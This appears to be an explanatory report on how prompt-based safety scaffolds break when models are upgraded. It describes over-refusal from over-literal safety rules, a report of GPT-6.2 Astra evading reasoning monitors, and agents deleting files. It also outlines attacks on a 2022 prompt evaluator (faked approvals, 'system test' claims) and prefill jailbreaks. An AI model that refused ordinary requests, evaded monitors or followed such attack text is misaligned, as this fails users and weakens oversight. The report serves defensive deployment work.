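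In Armstrong and Gorman's examples, the evaluator rejected requests about burglary, tax fraud and drug production, including ones framed as poems or stories, and allowed a question about the time of day. They had limited access to ChatGPT and did not test the evaluator systematically, but they invited readers to attack it and estimated a 95% chance that someone would break that exact version within a week.

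Readers broke the template almost at once. It formed one text with the user's message, so an attacker could imitate its closing line and add an invented approval, or claim that the message was a system test that required a "yes". Armstrong and Gorman had warned in a footnote that a real system must keep the template and the message separate. Marking each line of the user's message with a symbol stopped at least one attack, until the attacker adapted it.

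The evaluator also blocked harmless messages. It rejected all four that one commenter tried, including a request for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. Another commenter replaced Yudkowsky with "an AI researcher" and dropped the request for an explanation. That version let several ordinary questions through and still rejected the malicious examples.

Several readers objected that the model had to answer "yes" or "no" in its first word, so the explanation could only justify a decision already made. Armstrong and Gorman agreed that the reasoning should come first. One reader suggested going back to the completion method and comparing the probability that the first word is "Yes" with a safety threshold. ChatGPT showed its users only text, not probabilities, so another reader asked it to state its confidence as a percentage. On repeated tries, the answers ranged from 90% "no" to 100% "yes",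 and one gave 100% "no" above an explanation that clearly meant "yes". A third reader produced a reply that would have passed a simple search for "yes" or "no", even though the text as a whole was a rejection.

The comments also show that replacing the protected model can turn a correct approval into a mistake, even if the evaluator stays the same. When a reader got a suspicious message approved, someone replied in defense of the approval that ChatGPT did nothing dangerous with that message. Readers then found messages that the evaluator approved but that led a raw GPT model, which just continued the text, to write violent or dangerous content.

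Armstrong and Gorman expected the method to improve with more capable models, which would understand the instructions better and detect more attacks. One commenter predicted the reverse, arguing that the real Yudkowsky would probably refuse to send anything to a superintelligent chatbot, so a model that imitated him more accurately would block everything.

No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction by running the same evaluator on a completion model and a chat model and comparing the results. A fair test would give a base model and its chat-tuned version the same messages, and count wrong verdicts separately from unreadable ones.

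The closest successor, *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), compares two chat models as evaluators. It drops the persona, asks for the reasoning before the verdict, and puts each message to the evaluator several times. The defense targets attacks that add random capitals, scrambled words and other noise to a harmful request until one variant works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama-3-8B each blocked at least 99.5% of the messages in every set of noisy prompts. Of 250 ordinary messages, Claude blocked none and Llama blocked one. That is far better than four false alarms in four attempts, but the model, the wording, the order and the number of tries had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

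The new template also reversed the meaning of the verdict, so "yes" now meant a message was dangerous. A deployer who updated the template but kept the old parser would have let in the messages the evaluator flagged as dangerous.

### Verdicts that the parser cannot read

An invented example shows how much a parser can matter. An old model receives 1,000 harmful messages. It recognises 95% of them and always answers in the expected form, so the system blocks 950. The deployer then switches to a new model that recognises 99%. But the new model often adds explanations to its verdicts, and the parser cannot read 10% of them. If the software treats an unreadable verdict as "allow", 100 messages pass unchecked. Of the other 900, the system blocks 99%, or 891.

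The better judge has made the system worse: 109 harmful messages now get through, up from 50. If r is the share of harmful messages that the model recognises and u is the share of verdicts that the parser cannot read, the two possible rules block these shares of harmful messages:

Unreadable means allow: r(1 − u)

Unreadable means block: r(1 − u) + u

Under the second rule, the system blocks 991 of the 1,000, but it also blocks a tenth of harmless messages, regardless of how the model classified them. A service that receives 50,000 harmless messages a day would block 5,000 of them because of a formatting problem. Under the first rule, the upgrade does harm once u exceeds about 4%, since 0.99 × 0.96 is roughly the old 0.95.

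These figures assume that unreadable verdicts are equally common for harmful and harmless messages, which may not be true. An evaluator checking a request for a weapon recipe might answer "I can't help with that" instead of giving a verdict. If most unreadable answers are refusals like this, counting them as "block" blocks few harmless messages, while counting them as "allow" lets the worst messages through. A deployer therefore needs to know what the unreadable answers contain as well as how many there are.

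The system can also ask again when it can't read an answer. If the second attempt fails 10% of the time, independently of the first, the unreadable share drops to 1% and the system blocks about 980 messages even under the lenient rule. Armstrong and colleagues asked Claude five times and Llama 25 times. Each "yes" added two points towards blocking and each "no" subtracted one, so a message was blocked if more than a third of the readable verdicts were "yes". They left out answers in the wrong form, which were a problem with Llama but not with Claude.

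Repetition helps with random failures. If each attempt fails 10% of the time, five independent attempts would all fail on one message in 100,000. Repetition helps much less if something in the message makes the model refuse or ramble every time. In that case no votes are counted and the total is zero. Armstrong and colleagues' published rules block a positive total and allow a negative one, but don't specify what happens at zero.

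### Output formats that changed between versions

GPT-4 had this problem in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions on the same tasks. The researchers gave each version 50 easy programming problems, asked for "the code only" and sent the answers straight to an automatic judge. The March version passed 52% and the June version 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks for display in a chat window, and these stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, its pass rate was 70%, compared with 52% for March. The newer version wrote correct code more often, but a program that used its answers directly would have failed most of the time.

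Results changed even more on a yes/no task, the kind that a prompt evaluator performs. Chen and colleagues told the model to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. The March version did this correctly in 99.5% of cases and the June version in 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets, but it kept capitalising the first letter of the answer. A parser that looked for an exact match would have missed almost every answer, though one that ignored capitals would still have worked.

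Over the same three months, GPT-4 became safer by default. It directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%. With a well-known jailbreak, it answered 31%, down from 78%. So a change in capitalization could have broken a scaffold even as the model's own refusals improved.

Changes in a model's output format can also help deployers. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, which expected every reply to follow a fixed pattern. The March version often found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong form, so the software could not parse it. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the June version.

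These are old models, and OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates. But some providers' model names point to whatever version is current, so behaviour can change even if the deployer changes nothing. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

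### Refusals that depend on the chat template

The format can also change whether a model refuses. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on 400 direct harmful requests in several layouts. In a plain-text layout, 11.75% of the requests succeeded. Adding the instruction tags that the model had learned to expect around a user's message cut the rate to 2.75%, and adding Meta's recommended safety prompt as well cut it to zero. The tags accounted for most of the drop, but the safety prompt was added after them and could lower the rate only by the remaining 2.75 percentage points. On an easier set of 520 requests, almost none succeeded in any layout, so a deployer who tested only on that set would have missed the effect.

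More recent models show it too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small chat models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Full chat template | Role markers removed | Non-chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.3% | 35.4% |
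| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 48.8% | 33.9% |

All three models were safest with their own template. For Qwen, removing only the markers that show who is speaking reduced safety more than dropping the chat format entirely. This suggests that reusing one model's template on another could be risky if it only partly matches the new model's format, though Budathoki and colleagues did not test that case.

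One explanation is that models learn to make safety decisions at a particular place in the text. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues that these decisions rely too heavily on the template region, the fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the start of the answer. If so, a scaffold that changes or omits those tokens can weaken refusals, even though the tokens have no safety content.

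The risk falls mainly on deployers who run open models on their own machines and build the text themselves, because a hosted chat interface applies the right template automatically. Old completion-style scaffolds are the obvious danger, since they write the whole document as plain text. Harmful requests succeeded more often against all three models in the non-chat format than with the full chat template.

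A deployer who includes the safety prompt in fine-tuning data as a precaution can weaken its effect. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on school maths, which has nothing to do with harm. When they used the safety prompt both during training and afterwards, the success rate of harmful requests rose from zero to 18%. When they added the prompt only after training, the rate was about 1%, and the maths score was 30.0 instead of 33.5.

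Budathoki and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used only harmless material for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8% with the chat template and to 29.8% without it. On another set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate rose from 16% to 51% with the template and only to 19% without it. The researchers suspect that training on many harmless answers in the chat format weakens the link between the role markers and refusal. The chat template cannot be the whole cause, since most of the damage disappeared when the large and small models used different formats. Still, a company that fine-tunes or distils each new model for its own use faces this risk at every upgrade, and a safety prompt that worked on the model as released may be less effective on the company's version.

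### The removal of prefill from Claude

Prefill was the closest thing to a completion interface that chat models still offered. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rejects any request that ends with a prefill, returning a 400 (invalid request) error. Earlier models still accept prefills, and deployers can still include complete assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation. Anthropic says models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefill are unnecessary, and it suggests a replacement for each use.

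| What deployers used prefill for | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format or a classification label | Structured outputs, which hold the answer to a set schema, or a tool with a fixed list of labels |
| Skipping the preamble | An instruction to answer directly, tags around the answer, or software that strips the preamble |
| Avoiding needless refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
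| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the last words and asks the model to go on |
| Repeating reminders in long conversations | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools |

For a prompt evaluator, the first replacement, a fixed list of labels, is better than a prefill. A prefill only made a readable verdict likely, as the results for Phi-4 show, whereas a fixed list rules out preambles and stray capitals. The list should probably include a label besides "safe" and "unsafe". One of the commenters on the 2022 evaluator had already built a version with a third verdict, "flag", which sent difficult cases to a person. None of the replacements supplies a probability, so a deployer who wants to adjust a threshold needs another way to get a score.

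Reminders are a harder case because, in the user's turn, the model has to distinguish them from text that the user wrote. A prefilled reminder appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had already accepted the rule. Anthropic gives no figures on whether reminders work equally well in the user's turn.

Losing prefill may also improve safety. Attackers have long used it to start a model's answer with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's the answer", and the model may then give help it would otherwise have refused. Attackers can no longer do this to the new Claude models through Anthropic's interface, but anyone who runs an open model can still write the start of its answer.

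The 400 error is easier to notice than a parser that fails on one verdict in ten, because every prefilled request fails. But deployers often write error-handling code that keeps a service running when a secondary component breaks. If that code treats the safety check as secondary, upgrading from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 could disable the check for every message while the chatbot runs normally.

Replacing a prefill with a plain instruction can bring back the original problem. In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, the instruction worked almost as well as prefill on Gemma-2-9B, but it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's MMLU score from 65.1 to 58.1, while prefill raised it to 66.0. Those models are much weaker than current Claude models. Anthropic says its current models can reliably match complex formats when told to, especially if the software retries failed attempts. A deployer using this approach still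 has to decide what happens to a message when the last retry fails.

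## Safety rules that newer models follow too literally

A safety rule that is correctly placed and formatted can still cause problems on a newer model because the model follows it too literally. Many deployers wrote their rules for models that overlooked or forgot instructions, so they used capital letters, repeated the important lines and left out exceptions, which would have given those models more to get wrong. A model that follows instructions more closely doesn't need the emphasis, and it applies the rule wherever the wording fits, including in cases the deployer never considered.

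### One rule and two models

Suppose a user gets a pharmacy chain's chatbot to state how many painkillers would be fatal. The company then adds "CRITICAL: NEVER discuss medicine doses" to the system prompt and repeats it at the end.

The old model follows this rule inconsistently. When someone asks about a fatal amount, it usually refuses, because both the rule and the model's safety training push it towards refusal. When a customer asks how often to take the tablets they have just bought, its training to be helpful outweighs the rule, and it repeats the directions on the packet. The company gets few complaints and decides that the rule works.

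The new model follows the line almost every time. It refuses nearly all the questions about fatal amounts, but it also won't tell customers what the packet says, or help a parent who has given a child the same dose twice by mistake. With invented figures, 1,000 questions about doses might turn out like this:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused (out of 100) | Ordinary questions refused (out of 900) |
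|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 45 |
| New | 99 | 810 |

The upgrade prevents 19 dangerous answers but turns away 765 more ordinary customers. Discriminability, a measure of how well the system tells dangerous requests from ordinary ones, falls from about 2.5 to 1.0, even if the new model understands the questions better. The company's wording never separated the two kinds of request. The old model separated them by not following the wording literally, so tests on that model barely showed the mistake in the wording.

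Absolute rules also clash with each other. The same system prompt might contain "ALWAYS answer questions about our products", and a question about the dose of a product falls under both rules. An inattentive model may follow one and ignore the other, while a model that tries to obey both has to decide which matters more, with no help from either rule. Anthropic found such clashes in its own use of Claude Code, where a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from the system prompt, the user and stored guides called skills. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully first. Conflicting guidance can also have worse effects, and OpenAI warns that it may make GPT-6 Astra stop work early.

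Telling a model what to do when in doubt can make it apply a rule even more broadly. Anthropic warns that phrases such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" make Claude Opus 4.6 use tools too often. "If in doubt, refuse" could similarly cause too many refusals, particularly in a model that is good at finding possible ambiguities.

### The Prompting Inversion

The most direct test of a restrictive prompt on older and newer models uses arithmetic problems. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) gave three OpenAI models grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Khan gave each model every problem alone, then with a request to think step by step, and then with a constrained prompt called "Sculpting".

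The constrained prompt called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without outside common sense or real-world knowledge. The model also had to show all its arithmetic and label its final answer. Khan wrote these rules to prevent errors seen in less capable models, such as unjustified assumptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

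| Model | Problems | Problem alone | Step by step | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

The constrained prompt worked better than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but worse on GPT-5. Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion" and compares it to a guardrail becoming handcuffs. But GPT-5 did no worse with the constrained prompt than with no instructions, as the prompt's uplift fell from nine points on GPT-4o to zero on GPT-5.

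The GPT-4o result is weak evidence, because a lead of 97% to 93% on 100 problems is a difference of four problems. Even if the two prompts gave different results on only those four, chance alone would give all four to the same prompt one time in eight. The GPT-5 result is stronger evidence. On the full set, GPT-5 made 79 mistakes with the constrained prompt and 48 with the step-by-step prompt, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

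Khan blames "hyper-literalism" for the losses on GPT-5. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 interpreted this as twice as old with the step-by-step prompt, but with the constrained prompt it added two years to the one and got three. In another problem, a girl sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and at the same price on Tuesday. Under a rule against using common sense, GPT-5 raised the possibility that "the same price" might mean the same total revenue, and concluded that it could not give an answer. This looks a lot like over-refusal, because the rule kept GPT-5 from dismissing an ambiguity that an ordinary reader would ignore.

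Khan's own error counts, however, suggest that literal reading explains only a small part of the reversal. Going by the type of error, the constrained prompt removed six errors that GPT-4o made with the step-by-step prompt and added two through excessive literalness or rigidity. On GPT-5, it removed one and added three. The net effect went from four problems gained to two lost, a swing of six. Five of those six came from GPT-5 no longer making errors that the rules had prevented on GPT-4o, and one came from added rigidity. The counts are tiny, but they fit better with the rules having lost their purpose than with the model having become much more literal.

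The paper has other weaknesses. Khan ran each problem only once per prompt, and some of the worked examples contradict themselves. Khan presents one response as a failure of the step-by-step prompt, but it ends in the right answer. In the phone example, the reasoning leads to 15, but Khan records the model's answer as 12. Khan also identifies GPT-5 as a preview version dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is unclear which model produced the figures.

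The arithmetic results apply to safety only by analogy. A rule that lowers accuracy on a maths test by two points is a bad rule, but a safety rule with the same effect may be worth keeping if it prevents a rare and serious harm. SPLX's overall scores followed a similar pattern, in that a stricter safety prompt helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5, but they give no evidence that literal reading was the cause.

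### Safety prompts and harmless requests

Researchers had already found that safety prompts can cause over-refusal. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how safety prompts change a model's internal representations of requests. The models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one typically moved the representations in a direction associated with refusal, even for harmless requests, which made the models more likely to refuse without making them much better at recognizing harmful requests.

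Zheng and colleagues then trained a prompt made of numbers instead of words. This prompt pushed harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Because the numbers were fitted to one model's internal representations, a deployer could not simply reuse the prompt with the next model, whose representations would differ.

In Gupta and Tanwisuth's more recent measurements, system prompts mainly changed how readily models refused, which agrees with the main finding. Neither study shows that a more obedient model moves further towards refusal than its predecessor. With Liu and colleagues' second-round detection prompt, a stronger Gemini model wrongly flagged about four times as many honest students as GPT-4.1-mini did. This hints at how large such a difference could be, but they did not test whether obedience explained the gap.

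### What developers advise

Developers tell deployers to tone down old prompts, but most of this advice concerns productivity rather than safety. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". The advice applies to prompts that deployers wrote to get earlier models to use their tools or skills more often. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect.

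The same guide recommends adding safety instructions for Opus 4.6, which might otherwise delete files, overwrite shared work or post to outside services. Anthropic's sample prompts also still contain strong wording. One tells Claude never to speculate about code it has not opened, and says it "MUST" read any file the user mentions. Softening every emphatic line in a system prompt would go well beyond Anthropic's advice.

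OpenAI advises against unnecessary use of words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" in prompts for GPT-5.5, but makes an explicit exception for "true invariants, such as safety rules", required output fields and actions that should never happen. For judgment calls, such as whether to search again or ask the user a question, it recommends decision rules that state when to act. OpenAI provides no measurements to support this advice.

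Deployers still have to work out which of their rules should hold without exception. "Never send a payment without the customer's confirmation" probably should. The pharmacy wanted the model to judge what the customer was asking, so "Never discuss medicine doses" should not, even though it concerns safety and contains the word "never".

The shortened Claude Code prompt is the best-known example of a developer removing old rules. Anthropic used to tell Claude to write no code comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and to create no planning documents unless the user asked. These rules were sometimes wrong, since very complex code may need longer comments, but Anthropic accepted that because older models would otherwise have written many incorrect comments. Anthropic now tells Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

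The cut of over 80% also exaggerates how much guidance disappeared. Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills that Claude loads when it needs them. It also removed tool instructions that repeated the tools' own descriptions.

Anthropic says that some of the strong wording was meant to prevent worst cases, such as Claude deleting files, and that newer models made many of those constraints unnecessary. But its detailed examples are about comments and documents, and its only measurement is performance on coding evaluations. If a model deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks, a 500-task evaluation has about a 5% chance of catching it. Anthropic also tells developers not to overconstrain skills "except in highly important areas", which presumably include preventing data loss.

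In *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, a post on Anthropic's developer blog, Lance Martin (2026) describes a small customer-support test in which an outdated instruction to check orders again raised the cost per ticket by about 23% without improving performance. In the same test, having a second model review every tool call raised the cost by about 89%, from 1.81 to 3.42 cents a ticket, without improving accuracy.

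The second result is a poor reason to remove permission checks. Accuracy on a small set of support tickets is weak evidence about rare harmful actions, and Naik and colleagues found that checks before each tool call fixed many of Claude Opus 4.5's failures. But Martin shows how quickly the need for a check can change. When Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to build an app for making games, an evaluator tested the app after every stage. With Opus 4.6, the next version, the evaluator tested only the finished app.

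### Caution that builds up

*Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's advice for its newest model, says that caution can build up until an agent asks for approvals it doesn't need or holds back routine work. Among other changes, it recommends removing lines from the system prompt and from the notes and rules that agents carry with them.

Anthropic recommends giving Fable 5 a place to record lessons from earlier work, including corrections, but an agent could follow these notes too literally. Suppose an agent edits a shared file, a user objects, and the agent writes down "always ask before editing shared files". The user may have been objecting only to that edit. After dozens of similar lessons, an agent that obeys them all has many reasons to stop, even if no one meant them to apply together. To keep notes useful, Anthropic suggests recording why each correction mattered and deleting notes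 that turn out to be wrong.

A deployer can also mistake a different fault for excessive caution. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops a long task too early and lists the remaining work or offers to continue. This happens more often at low and medium effort, when the model thinks less. To a user, it may look like a needless request for permission, but removing safety rules would not necessarily fix it.

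Correctly identifying the rule that causes a problem may not help conversations already in progress. Fable 5.2 can reject a request if the system prompt or an earlier message has changed since the model's previous reasoning. Anthropic therefore tells developers to edit prompts only for new conversations and to add changes to existing conversations in the newest turn. After a company softens a rule, some of its agents may keep working under the old version for some time.

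### Rules that become too narrow

Literal reading can also make a model apply a rule too narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another on its own or infer requests the user didn't make, particularly at lower effort. In Anthropic's formatting example, a developer who wants a format used in every section should say so.

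The same literalness could weaken a safety rule. A company might tell its chatbot not to reveal customers' phone numbers. An old model might also withhold home addresses because it infers that the rule is meant to protect privacy. A more literal model might never reveal a phone number but give out the addresses. A test that covers only phone numbers would show an improvement.

Anthropic describes a related problem in code review. Instructions such as "be conservative" or "only report high-severity issues" may make Sonnet 5 report fewer bugs than an earlier model, even though it finds more. In a hypothetical program with 100 bugs, the old model might find 60 and report 54, while the new one finds 80 but reports only 45 because it follows the instruction more literally. Anthropic does not say how large the effect is.

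A prompt evaluator could fail in the same way. If an old evaluator flagged too many harmless messages, its deployer might have added "only flag clear threats". A newer evaluator that followed this instruction more literally would let subtle attacks through even though it recognised them. This would make the system less safe, whereas the failure in the pharmacy example mainly made it less useful.

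Anthropic suggests having the reviewing model report every problem it finds, with its confidence and an estimate of severity, and leaving a later step to decide which ones matter. If a developer wants one model to do both, the instructions should describe the standard concretely, for example by asking for any bug that could cause a test to fail, because words like "important" are too vague.

### Whether obedience should make good rules work better

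If newer models follow instructions better, a safety rule should become more effective after an upgrade, provided its wording matches its purpose. If the pharmacy's rule had covered only the 100 dangerous questions, the new model would have refused 99 of them instead of 80, and the rule would have blocked none of the 900 ordinary ones.

Developers' experience supports the objection. Anthropic finds that Sonnet 5's literal reading generally helps carefully tuned prompts and systems that need predictable behaviour. It also recommends explicit limits for Fable 5, which occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email. Developers no longer have to list every case for Fable 5, because a short instruction is enough to make it pause only before destructive or irreversible actions, when the scope of the work really changes, or when it needs something only the user can provide.

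Deployers cannot assume that a rule is well written just because it worked on an older model, which may have ignored the rule when following it would have been a mistake. Better instruction following can also help an attacker, as Shi and colleagues saw with some Gemini models.

Giving the reason for a rule can help a model apply it as intended. Anthropic compares "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Claude can then generalise from the explanation. The pharmacy could likewise explain that it wants to avoid helping people harm themselves, and add that customers may still ask what a label says.

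Explaining the reason for a safety rule gives users something to argue with. If a chatbot withholds certain information because the user may not be medically trained, an attacker can claim to be a nurse. An absolute rule is harder to argue with but also blocks more harmless requests. When the danger is an action, such as sending a payment, a deployer can avoid much of this trade-off by enforcing the limit with a permission check.

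Anthropic's safety instructions for children's medicines show how much the right wording can depend on the model. Anthropic publishes several versions and tells developers to copy the one for their model exactly. All of them tell Claude to rely on the product's label for children's doses of over-the-counter medicines. One version forbids giving a number from memory. Another also forbids giving typical ranges, dosing tables and amounts calculated from the child's weight. A longer version keeps those prohibitions and adds that adults asking about their own medicine should still get the standard dose.

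These differences seem to correct opposite faults. Some models may have got around the rule and stated doses, while others may have started withholding doses from adults. This is only an inference, because Anthropic does not explain the differences or publish test results for them. Still, Anthropic has full access to its models and chose not to rely on a single wording of the rule.

Some upgrades need much less work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5 prompts should perform well on the newer model without changes, and Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 works well with existing Sonnet 4.6 prompts even though it reads them literally. Those assurances cover prompts in general, but a pharmacy's prompt could pass most of its tests on the new model and still contain one line that makes the model turn away nearly every customer who asks about a dose.

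## Prompts that ask for visible reasoning

Many safety scaffolds require a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning usually goes in a separate section, which the deployer's software removes before the customer sees the reply.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the practice of prompting for visible reasoning to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple maths word problems if the prompt contained examples with the intermediate steps written out. Others then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task. A model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output, so it can use the steps it has already written to work out the next ones.

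Suppose a bank's chatbot has five rules, such as never revealing another customer's balance. Before each answer, the model must fill in a section headed "Reasoning" that goes through the rules and notes which apply. The bank hopes this improves the model's judgement. This step also makes the model compare each request with the bank's own policy, which its training did not cover. The software saves the section so that a compliance officer can read it when a customer complains.

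### What the deployer can read

On Claude Opus 4.8, built-in thinking is off unless the deployer turns it on, so the bank's "Reasoning" section may be the only place the model works through the problem. On Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, thinking is always on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the interface never returns the raw reasoning. Deployers get an empty block unless they request a readable summary. Opus 4.6 and earlier models return the summary by default when thinking is on, so a deployer who relied on that summary could find the record blank after upgrading.

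According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the key ideas survive. But a compliance officer may care about a minor detail. If the original reasoning briefly included the possibility that the customer was an impostor and then dropped it, a fair summary might leave that out, and the officer does not have the original to compare it with.

Fable 5 can skip thinking on a request that it treats as simple, and then it returns no thinking block. It also returns none when the deployer forces it to call a particular tool, because the response starts with the call. A prompt evaluator that gets its verdict through a forced tool call therefore receives a label without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic says that on Fable 5.1, even the short progress notes that the model writes between tool calls arrive as thinking blocks, which are empty by default.

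Access to the reasoning would not guarantee effective oversight either. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### The refusal on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 also came with safety classifiers that can decline a request. One category, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers: a scratchpad section that the model fills in before answering, a "reasoning" field in structured output or in a tool's input, a running log of the model's private notes, and a demand for its full reasoning.

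The bank's "Reasoning" section closely fits that description. So do prompt evaluators that ask for the reasoning before the verdict, such as the 2025 successor to Armstrong and Gorman's evaluator. Asking for the reasoning first was an improvement on the original evaluator, but on Fable 5 it could trigger a refusal.

The refusal happens because the developer's safeguards conflict with the deployer's. It does not mean that the stronger model has become worse at explaining itself, since Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without the classifiers. Anthropic says that returning summaries instead of raw reasoning prevents misuse, which presumably includes competitors training their models on Claude's reasoning.

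If the bank hasn't set up a fallback, a second model that takes over when the first declines, a refusal arrives as a response with a success code, "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and no text. The software finds no "Reasoning" section to save and no answer to show. In a chatbot, the customer sees a blank reply or a stock apology. A prompt evaluator returns no verdict, which carries the same risk as an unreadable one. Monitoring that counts errors misses these refusals because of the success code, so Anthropic tells developers to count them separately. A refusal can also arrive halfway through an answer, in which case the deployer should discard the part already written.

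If the bank has named Opus 4.8 as its fallback, everything appears to work. Opus 4.8 fills in the section as it always did, and the software saves it for the officer to read. But the bank is now using the weaker model, which answers without built-in thinking unless the request turns it on. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation can also go straight to Opus 4.8. Because the instruction is in the system prompt, the switch could happen in any conversation. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but a bank that ignores the name might conclude that Fable 5 was hardly an upgrade.

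The terms have become stricter since June. In the launch version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic told deployers to name their own fallback models and promised not to charge for refusals that came before any output. Deployers can now let Anthropic choose the fallback, but Anthropic recommends none for this category, so under that setting the refusal stands. Anthropic also charges for the refusal. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000. The category now also covers Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic kept it unchanged from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

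### Replacing the instruction

Anthropic advises changing the prompt instead of retrying the request. Deployers can still ask for a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it or a summary of the actions taken. To see how the model reasoned, they should turn on the summaries and read the thinking blocks. The old wording may also appear outside the system prompt, such as in tool descriptions and skills, so Anthropic recommends searching all of these places during a migration.

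The bank could replace its "Reasoning" section with the rule that decided the answer and a quotation of the customer's words that made the rule apply. An officer can check the quotation against the transcript. But the bank would lose the record of the four rules that the model considered and set aside, which reviewers often want after a mistake.

For long tasks, Anthropic suggests a tool that shows the user a message exactly as the model wrote it, since the interface never summarises tool inputs. Anthropic warns against sending internal reasoning through that tool, so it cannot replace the old section.

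Turning thinking off to keep an old prompt working isn't always possible, and it carries risks. Fable 5 doesn't allow it, and Opus 5 allows it except at its two highest effort settings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that with thinking off, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its visible answer as ordinary text. The turn then ends normally and the call never runs, even if it was supposed to verify a customer's identity.

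### Self-checks on Claude Opus 5

Scaffolds often add a second instruction to check the answer once it is ready. For Opus 5, Anthropic recommends deleting lines such as "double-check your answer" or "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a helper model that the main one starts). Opus 5 already checks its work, and the instruction makes it check again. Anthropic calls this over-verification and says removing such lines saves tokens "with no loss in quality". It gives the same advice about separate verification steps in older software.

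The advice for other current models is the opposite. Anthropic's general guide, which covers most of them, says that asking Claude to check its answer against stated criteria reliably catches errors, especially in code and maths, but it names Opus 5 as an exception. For long tasks on Fable 5, Anthropic tells developers to make checking explicit and to have subagents compare the work with the specification at regular intervals. Anthropic finds that subagents with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. OpenAI's *Model guidance* likewise recommends giving GPT-5.5 tools to check its output and, for code, naming the tests to run. Fable 5 and Opus 5 belong to the same generation, so a deployer can't infer from a model's strength whether a self-check is still useful.

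Anthropic publishes no figures for over-verification and does not say whether "quality" includes safety. A model that already checks itself does not need a line such as "double-check your answer", which adds no information. But "Check that the answer contains no other customer's data" states a criterion that the model might not otherwise apply. If the bank deleted both lines to save tokens because they look alike, it could remove a safety rule.

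Opus 5 still benefits from safety instructions. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations, compared with having no system prompt.

### Step-by-step prompts and worked examples

If a model reasons without being asked, a prompt that asks for reasoning should add less. Several studies have measured how much it adds, mostly on maths. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave worked examples to five small open reasoning models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested step-by-step prompts and examples on 36 models with any switchable reasoning mode turned off. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested examples on 12 models in two tasks outside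 maths. In the table, AIME is a competition maths exam and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

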